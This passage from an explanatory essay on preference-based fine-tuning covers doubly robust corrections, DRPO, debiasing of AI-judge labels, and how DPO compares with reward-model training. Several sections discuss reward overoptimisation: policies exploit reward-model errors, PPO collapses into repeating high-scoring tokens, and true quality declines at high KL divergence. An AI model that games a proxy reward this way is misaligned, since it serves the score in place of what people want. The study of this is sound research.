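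Training on a fixed sample could also have harmed the outcome-only policy, even with perfect predictions. Suppose an outcome model correctly predicts 25 for every text, so that no policy is better than another. The researchers maximised an estimate that would then equal 25 times the average of π/π₀ over the sampled texts. If the policy doubles the probability of each sampled text, the estimate rises to 50, although the true value is still 25. With unlimited samples the estimate would stay at 25, because π/π₀ would average 1. With a finite sample and predictions that are nearly all positive, training can raise the estimate just by making the policy more likely to repeat the sampled texts. Those texts came from a model without the fine-tuning, so training could partly undo the fine-tuning and make the policy less convincing.

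PPO's usual safeguards, such as sampling new texts each round and clipping weights, avoid much of this problem. Lin and colleagues' baseline leaves them out, which makes it a simplified offline method related to RLHF. Its failure therefore does not show that PPO would have failed with the same outcome model.

The same effect may have inflated the results for weighting. Hong Kong ratings are never negative, so maximising the weighted average raises the probability of nearly all the rated texts. This resembles further fine-tuning on those texts, with more emphasis on the highly rated ones. Comparing weighting with fine-tuning alone for the same number of extra steps would show how much of its lead comes from the ratings.

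Drift towards the sampled texts explains GPT-4's choices better than it explains the correction of −2.753. A correction this negative requires the outcome-only policy to favour rated texts that the outcome model overrates. Bias would produce that pattern, though a few heavily weighted texts could also produce it by chance. Bias is a plausible explanation, but with one training run per method and no error margins on the values, the evidence doesn't rule out the others.

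### A deliberately reversed outcome model

Lin and colleagues also tested what happens when the outcome model is badly wrong. They changed the sign of every Hong Kong rating, so that 60 became −60, then fitted the outcome model to the reversed ratings and used it to train policies. The weighted part of the doubly robust objective still used the real ratings. GPT-4 then compared each policy with one trained by the same method on the original data, using 600 pairs per method.

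| Method | How often GPT-4 preferred the original version |
|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 54.6% (50.6–58.6) |
| Doubly robust | 45.6% (41.6–49.6) |
| Weighting only (two separate runs) | 50.5% (46.5–54.5) |

Reversing the outcome model harmed outcome-only training but not doubly robust training, as the theory suggests. The harm was small considering that the model was trained on the wrong goal, which fits the researchers' expectation that LoRA would limit changes to the model.

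However, the doubly robust policy did better with the reversed model, which the theory doesn't predict. The correction should remove the extra bias but increase the variance, because the residuals R − r̂ are now much larger. Lin and colleagues leave explaining the improvement to future work. One possible explanation is again the sign of the scores. With reversed predictions, the objective lowers the probability of the texts from π₀ and raises that of the real Hong Kong texts, which may have kept the policy closer to its fine-tuning data. Differences between training runs may also have contributed, and the confidence intervals don't include them because they cover only the choice of prompts. The two weighting runs had almost equal results, but one pair is little evidence of how much runs vary.

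Reversing every rating is also an unusual kind of confounding, because it makes the model wrong everywhere in the same way. Even a small sample of real ratings would reveal the error. In the earlier hate-speech example, a hidden factor distorted the ratings of some texts much more than others. Confounding that affects only rare texts would be harder to correct, because few of the real ratings would be for those texts.

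The method is appealing in practice because developers could fit the outcome model to a large confounded dataset and correct it with a small randomised one. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) takes the same approach to evaluating language models, using randomised records to correct values predicted by reward models that may also use confounded logs.

### Extending the correction to comparisons

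Xu and colleagues adapted the correction to the paired data that most RLHF uses. Their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), maximises the probability that people prefer the new policy's answer to the reference policy's, minus a KL penalty. It does not need a numerical reward. A preference model ĝ(y, y′) predicts the probability that people prefer y to y′. This can be a Bradley–Terry model or a more general one that allows cyclic preferences.

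Suppose a person compared y₁ and y₂, both from the reference policy, and let Z be 1 if they chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. DRPO compares a new answer y with both old answers using the preference model, then adds a correction:

½ [ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)] + ½ (w₁ − w₂)(Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)).

The estimate is the average over all records. If people choose y₁ more often than the model predicted, and the new policy favours y₁ more than y₂, the correction raises the estimate. When the two weights are equal, the person's choice has no effect on the estimate.

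In the shop, suppose 70% of customers prefer the plain reply A to the gushing reply B, but the preference model predicts 30%. The new policy sends each reply half the time, and the reference policy sends A 80% of the time. The true probability that customers prefer the new policy's reply is 0.44, counting identical replies as 0.5, but the model predicts 0.56. Of the recorded pairs, 32% contain one reply of each kind. The weights are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, so each such pair contributes ½ × (0.625 − 2.5) × (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.375 on average. The total correction is 0.32 × −0.375 = −0.12, which brings the estimate from 0.56 to the true value of 0.44.

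Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate without training on it. A small language model completed film reviews from their first five words, and a sentiment classifier supplied the "true" preferences. They trained a second policy with DPO and calculated that the classifier would prefer its reviews 68.1% of the time. They estimated this figure in 500 simulations, with the preference model and the reference policy each either right or wrong. The wrong preference model gave random numbers, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 pairs. The next table gives the typical (root mean squared) error when they repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model.

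| What is right | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Only the reference policy | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Only the preference model | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Neither | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. But when only the reference policy was correct, the error levelled off near 0.13 instead of falling towards zero, probably because the researchers clipped the weights at 100. An error of 0.13 in a probability could make a clear win look like a tie.

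### DRPO in training

Training required much tighter clipping, with DRPO keeping every weight between 0.04 and 2.5. Quite small changes to the policy are enough to reach the upper limit. For a 128-token summary, the policy only has to make each token about 0.7% more likely. Xu and colleagues prove that DRPO's guarantee depends on the errors in the preference model and the reference policy only through their product, but the guarantee does not cover this clipping. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Xu and colleagues generated new answers from the current policy throughout training, so the preference-model term did not depend on a fixed sample.

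The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer questions from the HH-RLHF data. GPT-4o mini judged the results. In summarisation, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. It also beat PPO and standard DPO. The reference policy in this task was misspecified because the researchers used a model fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data instead of the model that produced the summaries. They think this hurt the DPO methods.

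In dialogue, DRPO with the Bradley–Terry model did about as well as DPO, and DRPO with a more general preference model did best. The most relevant comparison here is between DRPO and PPO with the same reward model, where DRPO won 57% of the time. The researchers tuned PPO by trying three KL penalties and three learning rates. They had to use the least-trained of three reward models, because PPO tended to collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens when the reward model was overconfident.

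The 57% win rate is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the correction alone, because DRPO and PPO also differ in what they maximise and how they update the model. Training DRPO without the correction term would have tested the correction more directly, but the paper reports no such run. The margin of error may also be large. The reported win rates against the DPO variants are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 comparisons each. If the 57% also comes from 200 comparisons, its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%.

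On general instructions outside the training data, DRPO matched the DPO variants designed for noisy labels and beat the others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can have high variance when the policy moves far from the reference, and that they did not train substantially larger models.

### Correcting AI judges with a few trusted labels

Many developers now have an AI judge label most of their comparisons. The judge then serves as the outcome model, and a smaller set of human labels can correct it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods for making this correction.

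Debiased DPO starts with the ordinary DPO loss on pairs that the AI judge has labelled. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, so developers can calculate how the loss changes when the human label replaces the judge's. The method adds the weighted average of this change:

average loss with AI labels + weighted average of (loss with human label − loss with AI label).

If the judge always agrees with people, the second term is zero. The weights adjust for differences between the sources of the two sets of pairs. Neither source changes during training, so these weights do not become more extreme as the policy changes, unlike the weights used by Lin and colleagues and in DRPO. But for the same reason, the method corrects the labels on existing texts and gives no new information about texts that only the trained policy would write.

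The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), is closer to DRPO. The judge compares new answers from the policy with answers from the reference policy, and the human-labelled pairs are used to estimate the judge's bias. Here the weights do depend on the changing policy. A variant, DIPO+, adds a term that uses only the human labels.

Xia and colleagues tested the methods with judges to which they had added known biases. For film reviews, the judge favoured whichever review came first when the two were similar. For summaries, it chose the longer one if their lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. For dialogue, it favoured answers to which it assigned a higher probability. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. Those labels made up 20% of the data and came from a sentiment model for the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks,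 not from people. The policies had 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks.

The next table gives win rates, in percent, against the untrained policy's reviews, the dataset's reference summaries and the dataset's preferred answers. "Mixed labels" means the method treated AI and trusted labels alike. IPO, the basis of DIPO, maximises a preference probability instead of a reward. Training did not use GPT-6 Luna.

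| Method | Reviews | Summaries, Haiku | Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | Dialogue, Haiku | Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| DPO, all labels trusted | 89.9 | 81.6 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
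| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 57.6 |
| IPO, all labels trusted | 89.5 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 63.6 | 59.1 |

Debiased DPO beat ordinary DPO in every column, closing 29% to 55% of the gap to training entirely on trusted labels. The margins of error are about 1 point for reviews and summaries and 2 points for dialogue, so the dialogue gains are uncertain. Each figure also comes from a single trained policy. DIPO improved on IPO except when GPT-6 Luna judged the summaries. Haiku's verdicts measure how well the methods recovered Haiku's own preferences, so the smaller gains under GPT-6 Luna are a useful check on whether the answers improved more generally.

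DIPO+ gained the most, but the correction was not the only reason. Its extra term also doubles the weight on preferences relative to the KL penalty, which Xia and colleagues note is equivalent to halving the penalty. A fair comparison would also halve the penalty for DIPO.

The importance weights contributed little to the gain. Setting debiased DPO's weights to 1 for summaries lowered its win rate, as judged by Haiku, only from 74.6% to 74.0%, compared with 71.8% for ordinary DPO. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing the two kinds of label on the same pairs. The weights could have little effect because they were clipped by default to between 0.8 and 1.25, but a wider range of 0.7 to 1.43 made both DIPO and DIPO+ worse.

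More trusted labels generally helped debiased DPO. With 5% trusted labels, it beat ordinary DPO on summaries by 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge and by 0.4 points with GPT-6 Luna. With 30%, the margins were 3.8 and 1.9 points. DIPO, the corrected form of IPO, was less reliable. With 30% trusted labels and GPT-6 Luna as the judge, its win rate was 63.5%, compared with 68.8% for uncorrected IPO.

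Xia and colleagues used newer judges than Lin and colleagues did, but their study is not a replication of the 2024 result. They worked with pairs instead of ratings, and their baselines already included some trusted labels. Their experiments show that a correction can improve training on biased labels, but do not test whether training on an outcome model alone is worse than no optimisation.

### Human judgements of a corrected model

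The most direct evidence from human judges comes from image generation. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar correction to text-to-image models, using 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by an AI model. About 20 people judged roughly 800 pairs of images for each comparison without knowing which model had made each image. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to one trained on the uncorrected mixture 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. There was no clear difference in how well the images followed the prompt. The judges preferred a model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected model 54.0% of the time overall.

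The correction helped more when the AI labels were worse. When the labels agreed with people on about 83% of pairs, the correction raised an automatic preference score by 0.20 for the smaller of two image models. When they agreed on 93% of pairs, it raised the score by 0.02.

Pham and colleagues also show how the correction acts on a single pair. If people have labelled a quarter of the data, the formula moves the training target for each of those pairs from the AI label past the human label, by four times the difference between them. For example, if the AI model gives the second image a 30% chance of winning and a person chooses it, the difference is 0.7 and the target becomes 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1. Each human-labelled pair also represents three pairs that nobody checked, so a careless human label has a large effect. In their experiments, Pham and colleagues sampled human-labelled pairs more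 often and used a factor of 2 instead.

As with outcome models, the correction works best when the labeller was not trained on the same human labels. When the image model labelled pairs itself during training, its labels came to match human labels on 95% of them, and the correction added only 0.05 to the preference score.

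## Does training without a separate reward model avoid the problem?

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on recorded choices, but it still fits a reward model, which is implicit in the policy's probabilities. Policies trained this way also improve and then get worse. Whether DPO does better than RLHF with a separate reward model, called two-stage training here, depends largely on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the truth.

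### The reward hidden in the policy

DPO rearranges the exact solution given earlier so that the reward equals β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], called the implicit reward, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the implicit reward into the ordinary loss for reward models, so it fits the same recorded choices under the same assumptions about preferences. Only the set of available reward functions differs, because DPO can use only those that the policy's probabilities can express.

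DPO also completes the second stage of RLHF, because every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref). Substituting this reward into the exact solution, π_ref exp(r̂/β)/Z, gives π_ref × exp(log(π/π_ref)) = π, with Z = 1. In their 2023 paper on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward this way loses no generality if the policy is fully flexible. Under mild conditions, any reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt.

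Errors in the data therefore affect both methods. In the earlier college-admissions example, information about a grant has an average value of +1.2, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. If the reference policy includes the information half the time, DPO with β = 1 and unlimited comparisons reduces this share to 20%. The implicit rewards are log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 with the information and log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 without it. A separate Bradley–Terry model would learn the same gap of 1.39, and two-stage training would produce the same policy.

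*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that DPO's implicit reward exists only after training. Developers can test a separate reward model and correct its length bias before training a policy on it. With DPO, they have to change the data or the loss, or correct the implicit reward afterwards and derive a new policy from it.

### Decline within one pass over the data

DPO can raise the probability of answers that nobody has rated, even though it never searches for new texts with high scores. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so when training lowers the total probability of the recorded answers, the total probability of unrated answers rises.

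Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this kind of training leads to overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared three losses, each a function of the margin m, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's:

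- DPO: −log σ(m)
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO): (m − 1)²
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC): max(0, 1 − m)

For each loss and model size, the researchers tried seven values of β to let the policy move different distances from the reference. Every run made one pass over the data, and they also tested four intermediate versions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

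All three losses produced the familiar rise and then fall in win rates as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline did not require repeated training on the same pairs. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. One likely reason is that IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the margin grows.

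With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a single dip is weak evidence of a real decline. The repeated pattern is stronger evidence, and DPO and SLiC produced similar trends with a Gemma model on dialogue data. But the study included no PPO runs under the same conditions, so it doesn't show which method declines sooner. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, so the fit doesn't establish that their formula is the right one.

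For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting which summary people preferred had little or no correlation with the win rate of the model's own summaries. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who chose the version with the best accuracy or the lowest loss could therefore miss the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fact that very different policies can minimise DPO's loss. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and one person prefers the first while another prefers the second. The loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% going to a third answer that nobody rated. The same data would also leave a separate reward model's score for the third answer undetermined.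 But two-stage training applies the KL penalty to the answers the policy writes, which would keep the third answer rare unless its score was high.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers is not itself a sign of failure. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so moving the trained model away from that policy in any direction tends to make those answers less likely. In the experiments, win rates improved during the first part of this fall and declined later.

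### Weaker generalisation and a stronger penalty

Later studies support the main finding. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that direct alignment methods that collect labels on new answers during training also overoptimise, but perform better for a given KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that strong optimisation of an imperfect reward "inevitably harms" true quality at high KL divergences, with both PPO and methods like DPO. "Inevitably" is too strong, since true quality need not fall when the reward's errors are independent of it.

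The hidden, or implicit, reward also tends to generalise worse than a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same language model, data and loss. The implicit reward was usually less accurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers found that this was mainly because it relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

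Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak where data are sparse. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty allows a text to become up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as common. Their method, χPO, also penalises the average importance weight, which is the coverage measure C(π) from earlier. This reduces the maximum factor to roughly 11, ignoring constants. χPO replaces log w in the loss with w + log w, where w is the importance weight.

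In an example based on one from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a decent answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 0.5%, one worth 1 and the other 0, and all remaining answers are worth 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, and the true value falls from 0.255 to 0.20. χPO gives that answer only 3% of the time, and the true value rises to 0.47. A larger β, which strengthens the penalty, would raise DPO's value to about 0.42, but Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems no choice of β lets DPO match χPO. Their guarantee for χPO assumes that the policy can represent the best policy under χPO's penalty.

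### When each method has the advantage

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage training when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited to represent the truth. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that comparisons between the reference policy's texts are unlimited, and that training finds the exact optimum. They compare the methods by average true reward minus the KL penalty.

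| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can be better |

When the reward model is limited but the policy is not, two-stage training loses information that the policy could have used. The earlier warmth model, for example, must give good and flattering answers the same score. Fitted to unlimited comparisons in the three-answer example, it scores both 0.23 above ordinary answers, and training on it with β = 0.1 raises the true value from 0.523 to 0.621. A policy that can set the three probabilities separately can learn that people dislike flattery if it is trained on the same comparisons with DPO. Its true value then reaches 0.700, the same as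 with training on the true reward.

When only the policy is limited, a separate reward model can first learn the true reward, and training can then find the best available policy. DPO instead looks for the available policy whose implicit reward best predicts the recorded choices, and this may not be the best one. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

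If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO learns that people prefer the first and raises θ, which makes the best answer less likely. The table gives the results with β = 1 and unlimited comparisons.

| Training | Share of the best answer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between first and third | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48% | 2.17 |
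| Two-stage | 66% | 2.42 |

DPO can therefore do worse than no training even when nobody's choice is misleading and the reference policy covers every answer. This example is extreme because some pairs are compared more often than others, but DPO also does worse than two-stage training when all pairs are compared equally often.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer, to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. They did not include two-stage training in this comparison.

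Shi and colleagues suggest that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited to represent the function it must learn. A reward model scores a finished text, but a policy writes one token at a time, so the best policy must take into account at each token how every possible continuation would turn out. That makes the best policy a more complicated function than the reward.

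If the policy and the reward model are both limited but can express the same rewards, DPO and two-stage training do equally well. Otherwise either method can do better, even if one model can express every reward the other can and more. Each method ends with the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the result depends on which learned reward is more useful. Collecting labels on the policy's new answers can help DPO when both models are limited. But Shi and colleagues give an example with a limited policy and a perfect reward model in which DPO still does worse than two-stage training, even with a carefully designed way of choosing new answers.

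They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training did better than DPO when only the policy was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. DPO also did better when both were limited, which the researchers attribute to their particularly weak reward model. However, they used an online version of DPO, which learns from comparisons of newly written answers, so its advantage over a fixed reward model may come partly from fresh labels.

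### When comparisons are scarce

Even if both models can represent the truth, DPO may need more data than training a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which the policy writes two tokens and only k of d features of the first token affect the reward. With n comparisons, a separate reward model can have an average squared error of about (k log d)/n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. DPO can't benefit from the reward depending on only k features because its target for the first token also depends on what the second token is likely to be, which can make all d features relevant.

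With d = 1,000, k = 50 and a million comparisons, these expressions give 0.0003 and 0.001, ignoring unknown constants. But reaching the smaller error requires limiting the number of features used, which makes the method hard to compute. The researchers guarantee only √(k log d/n) for a practical alternative, or 0.019 here. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², and in that range the practical method's guarantee is too weak to prove any advantage.

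The experiments are more encouraging for practical reward models. Shi and colleagues trained the same language model as a reward model and, separately, with DPO, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As data became scarcer, the reward model learned preferences for both better and safer answers more accurately than DPO did.

### Three upper bounds

Xu and colleagues consider a different source of error, uncertainty about the reference policy. Developers who don't know its probabilities have to use an estimate, π̂_ref. Let ε_r be the typical error of the reward model and ε_ref the typical error of the ratio π̂_ref/π_ref, whose correct value is 1. The theorem limits how far each method's average true reward can fall below that of the best policy. Leaving out constant factors and a smaller term, the bounds are:

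| Method | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + ε_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + ε_ref |
| Doubly robust (DRPO) | β + √(v/n) + ε_ref × ε_r |

Here n is the number of comparisons, v measures the complexity of the set of available policies, and c is a positive constant. More data and a suitable β shrink the first two terms of each bound, but the last term remains. For DPO, β must fall slowly, in proportion to 1/log n. (The paper mistakenly prints the inverse.) If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.1 for PPO and DPO, and 0.01 for the doubly robust method.

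PPO's bound includes the full reward error because PPO trains on whatever the reward model predicts. DPO's bound includes the full reference error because DPO's implicit reward is based on the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. DPO's bound has no separate reward error because DPO fits its reward using the available policies, which the theorem assumes include the best one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where Shi and colleagues found an advantage for two-stage training.

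The actual loss can be much smaller than its upper bound, so the method with the smaller bound can still do worse. Suppose developers in the three-answer example wrongly believe that the reference policy gives all three answers equally often. The reference error is then about 3.4, although no policy in this example can lose more than 0.7. With β = 0.1 and unlimited comparisons, DPO reaches a true value of 0.785, compared with 0.700 when it uses the correct reference policy. The mistake helps because it makes good answers look more common than they are, but a mistake in the other direction would do harm.

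The product in the doubly robust bound is smaller than the reward error only if ε_ref is below 1. If developers overestimate the probability of every token in a 200-token answer by 1%, the ratio of estimated to true probability for the whole answer is 7.3, an error of 6.3. With errors that large, the doubly robust bound would be worse than PPO's. The theorem also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that no importance weight exceeds a fixed limit. DRPO often beat PPO and DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which are therefore better evidence about practical performance than the order of the three bounds.

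### Choosing which error to risk

Dropping the reward model makes the most sense when the available one is crude, the policy is large and flexible, and developers know which model wrote the rated answers. They then avoid the reward model's limitations without introducing a large reference error. A separate reward model is better when the policy is small or developers can train only part of it, when there are few comparisons, or when the answers came from unknown sources, although its errors then affect training in full.

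If the comparisons are confounded, or come from people whose tastes differ from those of the eventual users, neither choice removes the error.
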